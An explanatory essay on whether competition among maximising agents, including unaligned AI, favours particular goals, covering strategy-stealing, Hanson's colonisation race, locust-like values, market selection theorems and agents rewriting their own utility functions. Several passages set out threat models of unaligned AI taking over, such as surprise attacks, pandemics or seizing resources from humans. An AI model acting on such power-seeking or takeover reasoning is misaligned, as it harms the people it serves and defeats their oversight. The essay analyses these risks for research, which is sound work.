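Some people expect a world of many maximisers to end with one survivor. Two agents that want all the matter in the universe for different products can't both have it, and every new AI system is another claimant. An agent that expects stronger competitors to keep appearing may attack early, even at poor odds, because its odds will get worse if it waits.

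Conflicting goals alone don't show that a stronger agent would destroy its rival. A maximiser that values every tonne of matter equally is indifferent between a guaranteed 60 per cent of the universe and a 60 per cent chance of all of it, so it prefers the guaranteed share if fighting would destroy anything. The argument that an agent should fight now because its odds will worsen is stronger, because it is a version of the commitment problem. It depends on power shifting quickly and on agents being unable to bind their successors.

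*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* takes the opposite view, claiming that powerful agents with divergent goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference, and sees no reason to expect AI systems and humans to be different. Many of its examples come from nature, which is a biased sample because we can no longer observe the relationships that ended in extinction. Animals also rarely become a thousand times stronger than their neighbours within a generation, and bargaining protects the weaker side least when that happens. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), which considers a future with many AI systems in a roughly stable balance, describes its own ideas as highly speculative.

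Clifton's analysis partly supports both sides. AI systems of similar strength that can verify each other's promises would have strong reasons to settle, but a period in which they can destroy one another and can't yet verify promises would be dangerous. A settlement also covers only those with something to bargain with. Four equally strong AI systems might divide the world's steel equally among themselves, including the steel that humans and weaker AI systems now hold, unless at least one of the four cared enough about the current owners to insist on an exception.

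## Do an agent's goals affect how well it competes?

An agent's goals affect what it will accept in a bargain, and they might also affect how strong it is by the time it bargains. If a paperclip maximiser can gather resources as fast as any rival with the same holdings, competition won't favour one utility function over another, and the selection claim fails. If some goals make agents gather resources more slowly, agents with those goals may gradually lose influence without ever losing a fight.

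### Copying an opponent's strategy

One reason to think that goals make no difference comes from a proof about board games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never harms the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere, ignore it, and then follow the second player's strategy. If the strategy required a square the first player had already filled, they could make another arbitrary move instead. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

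Mathematicians call this a strategy-stealing argument. It doesn't show how the first player should play, and it works only if both players have the same options and an extra move never hurts. It fails in Go when the player who goes second gets bonus points, and in chess because having to move is sometimes a disadvantage.

In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor applied a similar idea to contests in which many players act at once. The rules divide a fixed total among the players based on their actions and possibly on some fact that nobody knows in advance. The game is symmetric, so no player has a special position. Players can form coalitions, which choose their members' actions together.

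Taylor proved that a coalition with three-quarters of the players can secure at least three-quarters of the total on average, provided it knows how the others choose their actions. The coalition splits into three groups the size of the opposition, and each group independently chooses its actions the same way the opposition does. The rules are the same for all four groups, so each can expect a quarter of the total. The result holds whatever the unknown fact is. It also doesn't require the coalition to coordinate better than its opponents, because members only have to act together within their own group.

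The guarantee is weaker if the coalition doesn't divide evenly into copies of its opponent. Suppose five players have 20 units each and each chooses red or blue. Everyone in the larger group then pays 10 units to each player in the smaller one. Two allies can choose different colours, so one of them is always in the smaller group. The coalition of the other three does best to split two and one, which leaves it with 50 units instead of the 60 it started with.

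In other games, a majority can take almost everything. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 100, and those who name the most popular number share the prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a random number, each outsider has a 1 per cent chance of naming it, so the coalition gets at least 99 per cent of the prize on average. The outsiders can't copy the strategy because they don't know the number, so copying doesn't protect a minority in every game.

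### Ninety-nine groups against one

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied this reasoning to competition between humans and unaligned AI, meaning AI systems with goals that humans don't share. Suppose unaligned AI holds 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans, helped by their own AI systems, hold 99 per cent. The humans can act as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI, and each group can copy whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence. The unaligned AI should then end up with only about 1 per cent of the influence over the long-run future.

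The strategy-stealing assumption is that an agent can copy whatever an equally resourced agent with different goals does to gain influence. In Christiano's version, the influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can later use it for whatever they decide they want. If an AI built a power station to run paperclip factories, for example, humans could build one too and decide later what to do with the electricity.

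This works only if the humans have equally capable technology, discover the AI's strategy or an equally good one while there is still time to use it, and can adapt it to their own situation. Taylor points out that the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's circumstances, such as its location, and that it isn't obvious how to translate another agent's plan to fit one's own. For example, a plan to mine the nearest mountain is no use to a group that lives on a plain. Her games also divide a fixed total, whereas 99 groups that copy an AI waging war may preserve their share of the world while destroying much of what is in it.

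Christiano himself raises eleven objections to the assumption. If humans can't build AI systems that are both capable and on their side, they can't copy strategies that require such systems. Even if they can build them, an AI that acts cautiously and waits for human approval may be less effective than one that doesn't, a loss researchers call an alignment tax.

Other objections concern the humans themselves. An unaligned AI could attack them with a pandemic or cut off their food, and they could not do the same to it. They might also quarrel with one another, follow laws and customs that the AI ignores, or lack a clear idea of what they are trying to achieve.

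People may also care less about the distant future than an AI does. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI. Suppose humans spend half of their 99 per cent on present enjoyment and compete with the rest. They still hold about 98 per cent of the resources devoted to the long run. If they spend nine-tenths, they hold about 91 per cent. After that, copying keeps their share steady.

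In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could be enormous if people would, on reflection, have wanted to give more weight to the future. Christiano agreed that he was worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future. He added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Dai also saw a conflict between keeping an AI under human control and letting it compete. An AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and a user who can't understand a subtle strategy can't easily approve of copying it. Christiano answered that the user could give an instruction as broad as making money while keeping the user in control of it, and the AI would act on what the user would want after careful thought. Dai suspected that this answer used a narrow idea of the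 user's wishes to argue for safety and a much broader one to argue for competitiveness. This is a problem for Christiano's 99 groups, because a group that stops to check every step with a human isn't doing what the unaligned AI does.

Some strategies can't be copied once a rival has used them. If an unaligned AI plans to kill almost everyone in a surprise attack, the equivalent strategy for humans is to destroy the AI first. They have the resources to do this many times over, but they have to know that the AI exists.

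Dai suggested that the assumption is better seen as a goal, since people would have to work to make it true. Christiano said he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, but would welcome a better name for the goal. His own evidence casts doubt on whether the assumption will hold by default. The assumption is more plausible for two AI systems with similar abilities and different goals, such as the paperclip and thumbtack maximisers, because neither has to care for humans or wait for their approval.

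### Races that everyone would like to stop

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether human values would be at a competitive disadvantage even if people could give AI systems any goals they liked. By goodness he means things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He expects human workers to be hopelessly uncompetitive beside advanced AI, but this doesn't settle whether human values can compete. Just as parents can hire a guard to protect their children without being good at fighting themselves, people might have AI systems do the work in service of human values.

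He distinguishes this from competition that makes everyone worse off, such as an arms race in which both sides would prefer fewer weapons. Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack maximisers are racing for 1,000 unclaimed star systems. If both travel slowly, each gets 500 and burns almost nothing. If both travel fast, each still gets 500 but burns 40 per cent of what it gets, leaving the equivalent of 300. If only one travels fast, it gets 900 and has the equivalent of 540 left, while the other gets 100. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, and a binding agreement would solve it.

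The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how such a race might develop over many generations. In his model, colonists send probes, which he calls seeds, to places rich in resources, such as stars. A seed that lands builds a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed places, so the first to arrive takes everything.

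Many seeds fail on the way. If a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to arrive, the colony has N/A successors on average. The speed of advance is the distance between one landing and the next, divided by the time between them. Colonists with more than one successor each could pull ahead by giving up some of that growth for speed, for example by launching earlier or travelling further. In the end, the leading edge consists of colonists who advance as fast as they can while averaging one successor each (N/A = 1), however many seeds they launch.

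At the frontier, colonists would use huge amounts of resources to make small improvements. Suppose a trillion seeds have to set out for one to arrive, and the risk of failure is the same over every stretch of the journey. Halving that risk would reduce the number needed to a million, so it would be worth using up to a million times as many resources on each seed.

These results depend on many generations of competition between colonists whose goals differ or can change. *Space races* contrasts the short journeys in Hanson's model with long-range settlement, which could cross the universe in few generations and give selection less time to work. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

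Coordination could prevent Hanson's race only if it began early enough. While the economy near Earth is still growing fast, later and richer expeditions can catch anyone who breaks an agreement. Once that growth slows, threats and rewards can't reach colonists who travel fast enough. A few who want to win at any cost could then start the race for everyone else.

### Goals that are a handicap in themselves

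A coordinated agreement works because all the parties regard the burned resources as a loss. Carlsmith's hardest case is an agent with what he calls locust-like values, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, so it doesn't see burning them as a loss. Such an agent can still be intelligent, since it has to build spaceships and outwit its rivals. But when it reaches a galaxy, it might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. The paperclip maximiser could do the same, but it would have nothing left to turn into paperclips.

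Suppose a locust replaces the thumbtack maximiser in the race for 1,000 star systems. It will travel fast, so the paperclip maximiser gets 300 systems' worth of resources if it races too and 100 if it doesn't. A locust that cared only about how many systems it consumed might still accept a deal in which both travelled slowly and it got 600 systems, leaving 400 for paperclips. But if the locust values speed for its own sake, as Carlsmith supposes, the paperclip maximiser has nothing to offer it. He expects the same difficulty with weapons, because a locust would be happy to keep building them.

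Carlsmith describes several other goals that could be a disadvantage. An agent with moral constraints may refuse to lie or steal when its rival is willing to do both. It may also reject a winning strategy that would cause suffering or require tyranny. An agent that cares about biological humans has to protect them from dangers that hardly affect machines. Protecting them might take a fixed amount of resources, which would matter less as the agent grew, but a rival could also threaten the humans to extract concessions.

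The effort of keeping its goals the same may also handicap an agent. A paperclip maximiser that builds a more intelligent successor has to make sure the successor still wants paperclips, while an agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip this step. An agent that stops to reflect may also fall behind one that doesn't, even though the less reflective agent might be making a mistake by its own standards, such as adopting a strategy it would reject if it thought about the consequences.

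Carlsmith admits that the argument is a little unfair because he can choose a rival that suits his argument. A cruel agent might have moral constraints too, and an agent with strange goals might have its own fragile dependants. It would be surprising if every possible utility function were equally competitive, so finding one that beats kindness isn't difficult. It is much harder to say whether an agent with that utility function will ever exist and hold enough resources to matter.

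Carlsmith also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, because agent A may be able to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. No agent today is a complete locust, but he thinks there may be steady pressure in that direction. An agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over one that doesn't.

### How large is the handicap?

Even a slight advantage in growth compounds. Suppose a rival starts with 1 per cent of all resources, so everyone else together has 99 times as much. If its growth rate is higher by a constant amount, the time it needs to draw level is:

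number of periods = ln(99) / difference in growth rates

The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. If the rival grows 0.1 percentage points faster per period, it needs about 4,600 periods, and if it grows 1 point faster, about 460. The figures for other starting shares are:

| Rival's starting share | 0.1 points faster | 1 point faster | 10 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,200 | 220 | 22 |
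| 1% | 4,600 | 460 | 46 |
| One millionth | 13,800 | 1,380 | 138 |

A rival that starts with a millionth of the resources instead of 1 per cent needs only three times as long to catch up. If growth never ended, keeping locusts rare would do little good, because even a tiny group would eventually dominate.

But growth may end. Suppose everyone else grows by 3 per cent per period and there is room for total holdings to grow a millionfold. Holdings will reach that limit within about 460 periods. A rival that starts with 1 per cent of the total will then have about 1.6 per cent if it grows 0.1 points faster than the others, or about 45 per cent if it grows a full point faster. Those shares may never change if defence is easy, but otherwise the rival could keep gaining by conquest.

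The physical universe seems to set a limit of this kind. The further away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes from us, so no probe can ever reach most galaxies. A paperclip maximiser that wants as many of the reachable galaxies as possible can expand almost as fast as a locust and postpone making paperclips until it has finished expanding. Its probes only need extra instructions for what to do at the end, which would be a tiny part of the data they carry. If this slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years, a smaller delay than a single unlucky collision could cause.

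The paperclip maximiser also has less reason to burn resources as the race nears its end, because using up a galaxy to go faster makes sense only if many more remain to be reached. It can keep all of the last galaxy it reaches, while a locust may have little left to do except burn what it already holds.

Even in Hanson's race, the fastest colonists don't necessarily determine what most of space is like. He assumes that a settled colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to conquer it. If a few colonists stay behind when the others leave, they can develop what remains and repopulate the region. The race selects only weakly against leaving anyone behind. Far behind the frontier, resources could therefore be used for almost any goal the first settlers happened to have, though the fastest-growing and most useful resources might already be gone.

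One reader of Carlsmith's talk replied on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, that ignoring locusts altogether might lose only about 20 per cent of the expected value of the future. The reader assumed an 80 per cent chance that defence will have the advantage in space, because resources there are far apart and hard to reach in time to attack them. The reader also assumed that the future would lose almost none of its value in that case and almost all of it otherwise.

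The 80 per cent figure is a personal judgement, and even if it is right, losing a fifth of everything is a large loss. The same reader acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge, which would force an agent to choose between efficiency and safety. Locusts would also still need to be controlled while nobody knew whether defence had the advantage.

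The reader described two further dangers that would remain even if defence were easy. One is a rush to launch probes, which would favour agents that don't stop to think. The other is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. The reader thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that advanced agents could cause it. If so, an agent with very few resources could destroy everyone else's, and copying it would help nobody. In Christiano's example, the 99 groups would have to prevent the other 1 per cent from acting, rather than just keep pace with it.

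### Will competition keep shaping goals?

Some people expect competition to stop influencing which goals survive. They argue that sufficiently capable agents will all see which strategy gains the most resources and follow it until they can safely pursue their own goals. If they can also build successors with exactly the same goals, the mix of goals will change little from then on. Machines have an advantage over living things here because they can compare several copies of their instructions and correct any errors. A single dominant agent might end competition even sooner by preventing rivals from arising.

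Those who expect competition to continue doubt that successors can keep an agent's goals so faithfully. Copying a written goal isn't enough if the goal depends on how a mind understands the world, because a more intelligent successor may understand the world differently. Checking that a successor has kept the goal takes time and resources. Agents that check less can redesign themselves sooner and spread more copies, so competition may favour agents that tolerate some change in their goals.

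How much this matters depends on how much the checking slows growth. Suppose a careful agent grows by 3 per cent per period and gives up a hundredth of that growth to check its successors. A reckless rival that starts with 1 per cent of the careful agent's resources would need about 15,000 periods to catch up. But if each new design adds a percentage point to an agent's growth rate, and the checks keep the careful agent one design behind, the rival would need only about 460 periods.

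A paperclip maximiser that is reckless about its successors' goals may end up with successors that don't care about paperclips. Its goal then loses its influence just as surely as if a thumbtack maximiser had defeated it. This is a loss for any agent unless it is content for its successors to prosper whatever they want. Agents with more faithful successors leave more agents like themselves, but agents with less faithful ones may grow faster. Competition could therefore favour moderate loyalty to old goals, which would leave enough variation for selection to keep working.

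Competition might not end once one agent became dominant, because its parts might compete with one another for resources. If it suppressed all of this competition, it might stagnate. Carlsmith thinks that the best futures would need to restrain competition a good deal, at least to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing strong. That could mean limits on reproduction, weapons and the settlement of space, enforced for a very long time. He finds the idea frightening, because whoever had the power to enforce such limits could also use it for tyranny, or to prevent anyone from learning or trying anything new.

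If competition does continue, it need not drive every agent towards the same goals. Agents mostly have to adapt to each other's behaviour, and many different mixtures of behaviour can be stable. Living things have competed for hundreds of millions of years and still carry traits from distant ancestors that another lineage could have survived without. A paperclip maximiser's remote successors might likewise keep some of its habits and preferences, even if none of them still tried to maximise paperclips.

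## Which preferences survive in a market?

A paperclip maximiser could lose its influence just through trades it agrees to, even if all agents respect each other's property. It might gradually sell its claims on future resources until its share of all consumption is close to zero. Consumption here means using resources for what an agent ultimately wants, such as turning steel into paperclips, while saving means using them to have more later.

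### From firms to investors

Economists first used this idea to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. Critics had objected that managers lack the information to identify the most profitable decisions. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the reply to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. Alchian argued in 1950 that firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. In 1953 Friedman added that firms that happen to act like profit maximisers gain the resources to expand while others lose theirs, so economists can treat the survivors as profit maximisers. In the 1960s other economists extended the argument to investors, reasoning that those who forecast better would grow richer and their forecasts would have more influence on prices.

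Blume and Easley named the market selection hypothesis, the claim that markets shift wealth to agents with accurate beliefs, or to firms that maximise profit, until the others vanish. Alchian himself made a weaker claim. Competition can't select a profit-maximising firm if there isn't one, and a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, as a runner can win a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

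### Patience and accurate beliefs

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a version of the hypothesis for agents that maximise expected utility. Their result applies to any Pareto-optimal allocation, a division of resources in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In such an allocation, an agent's survival depends only on its discount factor and its beliefs. They say an agent vanishes if its consumption approaches zero.

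The proof requires total resources to stay within fixed limits. To apply it to a market, Blume and Easley also assume that the market is complete, meaning that agents can bet on every possible outcome at every date. Trade in such a market leads to a Pareto-optimal allocation.

The simplest case is one in which each period's outcome is independent of earlier ones, like the toss of a coin. For this case Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each agent a survival index:

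survival index = ln(discount factor) − belief error

The belief error is the average of ln(true probability / believed probability), weighted by the true probabilities. It is zero if the agent's beliefs are accurate and positive otherwise. An agent vanishes if any other agent has a higher index.

Suppose two agents trade and bet on a fair coin every period. Both have logarithmic utility, so doubling their consumption is always worth the same to them, and both know that the coin is fair. One has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.98. They start by consuming equal amounts, and after t periods the more patient agent, with the factor of 0.99, consumes (0.99/0.98)ᵗ times as much as the other. Its share of total consumption is about 73 per cent after 100 periods and 99 per cent after 500.

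This is because the patient agent consumes 1 per cent of its wealth each period and the impatient one 2 per cent. If they had started with equal wealth instead of equal consumption, the patient agent would have consumed half as much at first and caught up after about 68 periods.

Now suppose the patient agent wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. With logarithmic utility, an agent divides its bets according to the probabilities it believes in, so the patient agent stakes 60 per cent on heads while its rival stakes 50. Each time the coin lands heads, the patient agent's wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 relative to its rival's, and each time it lands tails, the factor is 0.8. One of each leaves it 4 per cent behind, a loss of about 2 per cent a period. Its patience gains it only 1 per cent a period, so it now loses. The survival indices are as follows:

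| Agent | Believed chance of heads | Belief error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (0.99) | 50% | 0 | −0.0101 |
| Patient (0.99) | 55% | 0.0050 | −0.0151 |
| Impatient (0.98) | 50% | 0 | −0.0202 |
| Patient (0.99) | 60% | 0.0204 | −0.0305 |

The patient agent with the 60 per cent belief can stay ahead by luck for a long time. It is still ahead after 100 periods if the coin has landed heads at least 53 times, which has a probability of about 31 per cent. The probability that it is ahead falls to about 13 per cent after 500 periods and 1 per cent after 2,000.

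A patient agent can win despite a smaller mistake. If it puts the chance of heads at 55 per cent, it still has a higher index than its impatient rival and ends up with almost everything. The price of a bet on heads then settles to match its mistaken belief. The original hypothesis, that accurate beliefs win, therefore holds only if agents are equally patient.

Agents can also differ in how quickly they learn. Suppose two equally patient agents will both eventually discover the truth, but one considers a wider range of theories, with one more unknown quantity to estimate. That agent learns slightly more slowly, and Blume and Easley show that this is enough to make it vanish. It vanishes very slowly, however. With logarithmic utility, its consumption relative to its rival's falls roughly tenfold each time the number of periods grows a hundredfold.

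Several agents can tie for the highest index. If two equally patient agents put the chance of heads at 60 and 40 per cent, and the coin is fair, their errors are equal and both survive, but their shares of wealth swing widely. If they start level, the first has 92 per cent of the total whenever heads are six ahead, and the second has 92 per cent whenever tails are six ahead. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *The Market Organism* that when there are more than three possible outcomes, an agent that ties may still vanish if its beliefs lie between those of the others that tie with it.

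### Why the shape of the utility function drops out

A utility function also has a curvature, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Curvature affects how willing an agent is to take risks, and it affected survival in a model that Blume and Easley published in 1992. *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) explains that agents with accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility drove out all others in that model, as long as everyone saved at the same rate. In the later result, agents choose how much to save as well as how to bet.

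The argument for the later result uses marginal utility, the value to an agent of a little more consumption. If an allocation is Pareto-optimal, no exchange between agents A and B can benefit both, at any date and after any series of outcomes. It follows that:

B's marginal utility / A's marginal utility = constant × (A's discount factor / B's discount factor)ᵗ × (probability A gave to what has happened / probability B gave to it)

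If A has the higher survival index, the right-hand side eventually grows without limit. A's marginal utility can't fall towards zero, because A can't consume more than the total, which is limited. So B's marginal utility must grow without limit, which happens only if B's consumption approaches zero.

Curvature affects only how long this takes. Economists often measure it with a number, γ, which is 0 if every unit of consumption is worth the same and 1 for logarithmic utility. If both agents in the first example had a γ of 4, the patient one would have 56 per cent of consumption after 100 periods, 78 per cent after 500 and 99 per cent after 2,000.

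The proof assumes that marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A maximiser that values every paperclip equally (γ = 0) violates this assumption, but impatience would eliminate it even more abruptly. If two such agents differed only in patience, the less patient one would trade all its later resources for earlier ones, so it would consume everything up to a certain date and nothing afterwards.

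In these models, an agent's survival does not depend on whether it uses its resources for paperclips or thumbtacks. If a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser are equally patient and have the same beliefs, neither drives out the other. Selection acts on agents' beliefs, which are not part of the utility function, and on one feature of the utility function, the weight it gives to the future.

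Agents in these models don't need a minimum amount of consumption to survive. If each needed a tenth of all consumption, the impatient agent in the first example would fall below that level after about 216 periods. An agent that foresaw this might save more, but only if it cared enough about a time so far ahead.

### When curvature matters after all

The result can fail when markets are incomplete, because an agent with accurate beliefs may have no way to bet against one with inaccurate beliefs. Blume and Easley give an example in which two equally patient agents can save only by buying the same asset. The asset doubles their money every period, but one agent believes it triples the money. Both have a γ of 1/2, so each saves more when it expects a higher return. The accurate agent saves a quarter of its wealth each period, and the optimist saves three-eighths. The accurate agent's share of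 their joint wealth falls from 50 per cent to 16 per cent after four periods and 2.5 per cent after nine.

In this case, which agent wins depends on the curvature of the utility function. If returns stay the same but both agents have logarithmic utility, they save at the same rate whatever they expect, so the mistake makes no difference. If γ is 2, the optimist saves less because it thinks it can afford to, and it vanishes.

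Coury and Sciubba show that such failures are common in incomplete markets. If there are fewer assets than possible outcomes, different beliefs can lead an agent to make the same trades, so trading can't separate the accurate beliefs from the others. They also construct economies in which an agent that is both less patient and less accurate than its rival survives and affects prices. Two maximisers might be in a similar position if, for example, they disagreed about whose research would succeed and had no way to bet on it.

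Economic growth also makes curvature matter. If total resources grow at a steady rate, the agents' ranking depends on a modified index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − belief error − γ × growth rate

An agent with a high γ gets little from extra consumption when it is already rich. If it expects to be richer later, it prefers to consume more now, so growth makes it behave as if it were less patient. Suppose the patient agent has a γ of 2 and the impatient one a γ of 1, and both have accurate beliefs. The patient agent wins if resources grow by less than about 1 per cent a period, and the impatient one wins if they grow faster. Blume and Easley note that this effect does not depend on attitudes to risk, since it occurs even without uncertainty. If growth eventually stops because the reachable universe is limited, γ will no longer affect who survives, but by then the impatient agent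 may have most of the wealth.

A third exception arises if there are so many agents that somebody is always lucky. Massari's preliminary draft *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!* (2014) considers a continuum of traders (infinitely many, each with a negligible share). Half are skilled and learn from experience. Each unskilled trader is certain of one fixed probability, and together they cover every possible value. All traders have the same curvature and patience. The skilled group dominates if γ is above 1, both groups survive if it is exactly 1, and the skilled group vanishes if it is below 1.

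Nearly all the unskilled traders think that prices are wrong and expect to profit from this. If γ is below 1, the prospect makes them save more. Most of them lose, but some always have a fixed belief that happens to be close to what has occurred, and their gains make up for the others' losses. The skilled group can vanish even if its beliefs are correct, as they are if someone picks the coin's bias at random before the first toss. Prices still end up reflecting accurate beliefs, because only the traders who guessed well get rich.

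In a market with a fixed, finite number of traders, the best guesser would eventually stand out and the usual result would return. Blume and Easley therefore criticise an earlier argument about lucky groups for taking the number of traders to infinity before taking time to infinity. Massari defends the continuum as an approximation to markets in which many traders have similar strategies and too little time has passed to tell them apart. Which result is the better guide depends on how long competition lasts compared with the number of competing strategies.

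Norman points out that these theorems on accurate beliefs take the economy's true path as given. They don't cover an agent strong enough to make its own predictions come true.

### How maximising profit leads to ruin

Alchian and Friedman were writing about firms, and a firm's pursuit of profit can conflict with its survival. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm that has uncertain earnings and goes bankrupt when its capital runs out. The paper proves that such a firm is certain to fail in finite time if it maximises profit, defined as the expected total of all its dividends, with later ones discounted.

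Keeping money in the firm delays dividends. Some reserves are worth keeping as insurance against losses, but each extra pound adds less than the one before. Above a certain ceiling, the owner does better to pay out the excess, so the firm's capital never rises past that ceiling. Each time capital reaches the ceiling, there is some chance that a run of losses will use it all up before it returns there. If that chance were 1 per cent, the firm would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 such cycles and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

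A firm that pays a fixed dividend below its average earnings can last forever, because its capital tends to grow and ruin becomes less and less likely. If it earns m a year on average with a variance of s, pays out w and starts with capital y, then:

chance of lasting forever = 1 − exp[−2 × (m − w) × y / s]

Suppose a firm earns an average of £1 million a year with a standard deviation of £2 million (so s is 4), and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The ceiling that maximises profit is then about £8.4 million. If the firm starts with that much capital, its options include these:

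| Dividend policy | Chance of lasting forever | Expected discounted dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out everything above £8.4 million | 0 | £20 million |
| Pay £0.9 million a year | 34% | £14.2 million |
| Pay £0.5 million a year | 88% | £9.4 million |

The profit maximiser lasts about 120 years on average in this example, so certain ruin may still be a long way off.

Like almost any agent, this firm has an instrumental reason to survive. When its capital is nearly gone, it takes the same risks as a firm that cares only about survival. When its capital is near the ceiling, it chooses whatever brings the highest average earnings, however risky. It values survival only for the sake of future dividends, and because it discounts them, it never builds enough reserves to be safe indefinitely.

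A firm that doesn't maximise profit can still attract investors if it is productive enough. If it could turn each pound invested into £1.20 of expected discounted dividends, and investors require only £1.10, its owner can satisfy them and still have money left to put into reserves. Dutta and Radner consider this normal, because firms differ in productivity. Competition for funds would force every firm to maximise profit only if everyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, and even then all the firms would eventually fail.

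New firms don't change the outcome, provided some of those funded in each generation can last forever. If ten profit maximisers start up every year and last 120 years on average, there will be about 1,200 of them at any time. If one firm that will never fail also starts up every year, there will be 1,200 such firms after 1,200 years and 12,000 after 12,000 years. The share of profit maximisers among the survivors therefore approaches zero, though at these rates few industries last long enough for that to happen.

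### How profit maximisers can win

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, find that selection favours profit maximisers. In their main model, each firm has a single owner and pays for its inputs only from its own earnings. The owner decides how much to consume and reinvest. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return on its capital, that firm drives the other out.

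The two results rest on different assumptions:

| | Dutta and Radner | Blume and Easley |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Uncertain, so losses can bankrupt a firm | Certain, because everyone foresees prices |
| Maximising profit | Choosing dividends and risks for the highest expected discounted dividends | Getting the most revenue from a given budget |
| Returns to scale | Decreasing | Constant |

The definition of profit matters most. Blume and Easley's profit maximiser makes the best use of the money it has, and its owner decides separately how much to leave in the firm. Dutta and Radner's maximiser also chooses how much to pay out, and this choice ruins it once earnings are uncertain. A firm could follow Blume and Easley's rule and build up larger reserves than Dutta and Radner's maximiser would.

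Patience also matters for Blume and Easley's firms, because selection favours the owner with the higher product of discount factor and gross return. Suppose one firm earns 5 per cent and its owner has a discount factor of 0.96, while another earns 4 per cent and its owner has a discount factor of 0.98. The products are 1.008 and 1.019, so the less profitable firm drives out the more profitable one.

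Selection may also fail to make the economy efficient. As firms grow, they change the prices of what they buy and sell, and a different firm can then become the most profitable. Blume and Easley construct examples in which this makes the economy cycle endlessly.

Outside investors don't necessarily help competition eliminate firms that fail to maximise profit. If all investors have accurate expectations, they never fund such firms, so there are none to eliminate. If some have inaccurate expectations, they may fund such firms for as long as their money lasts, and in an incomplete market their wealth may even grow.

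## Can an agent survive by changing its own goals?

In the market models, each agent keeps the same utility function and either survives with it or vanishes. A software agent may instead be able to rewrite its utility function so that its rivals treat it better. Miller and colleagues argue that a maximiser would often gain by doing this. Under severe competition, it might have to keep making changes until almost nothing remained of its original goals.

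### Why a maximiser would change what it wants

Maximisers normally have a good reason to keep their goals. A paperclip maximiser that considers becoming a thumbtack maximiser will judge the change by how many paperclips it would lead to, because it still wants paperclips when it decides. A future self that wanted only thumbtacks would make few paperclips, so the maximiser will usually reject the change.

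Miller and colleagues accept this reasoning and look for cases in which it favours changing goals. Usually, the agent must expect the change to bring about more of what it wants now, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe at least part of its utility function.

The first condition can be met if other agents respond to the maximiser's goal itself, not just to its behaviour. In an extreme case, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot the maximiser and destroy everything it values unless it really starts to want something else. If other agents responded only to behaviour, the maximiser could keep its goal and simply behave differently whenever that would lead to more paperclips.

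Promises are a more ordinary example. Suppose the thumbtack maximiser could lend the paperclip maximiser a furnace that would yield an extra 10 tonnes of steel, in return for 4 tonnes afterwards. Once the paperclip maximiser had used the furnace, it would do better to keep the 4 tonnes. The thumbtack maximiser foresees this and refuses to lend. But if the paperclip maximiser visibly rewrites itself so that it minds breaking a promise as much as losing 5 tonnes of steel, it will hand over the 4 tonnes. The loan goes ahead, and the paperclip maximiser ends up with 6 more tonnes for paperclips than if it had cared only about paperclips.

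Threats work in a similar way. If retaliating against a thief would use up more steel than it recovered, a pure paperclip maximiser wouldn't retaliate, so thieves would have nothing to fear. A visible desire for revenge might deter them, and then the maximiser would never have to act on it. An intense dislike of giving in to threats could likewise persuade blackmailers to look for another victim.

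An agent can also change its goals to get more out of a negotiation. Suppose two agents have to divide 100 dollars and get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them would hate to receive less than 80, the other will probably accept 20. But if both have this preference, they both get nothing.

Suppose such agents meet at random and the more successful kind spreads. Two ordinary agents split the money equally, and a fraction h of the population insists on 80 dollars. An insistent agent gets 80 × (1 − h) on average, and an ordinary one gets 50 − 30h. These are equal when h is 0.6, so the population settles at 60 per cent insistent agents. Each agent that became insistent had a reason to do so at the time, but everyone now gets 32 dollars on average, down from 50 before any of them changed.

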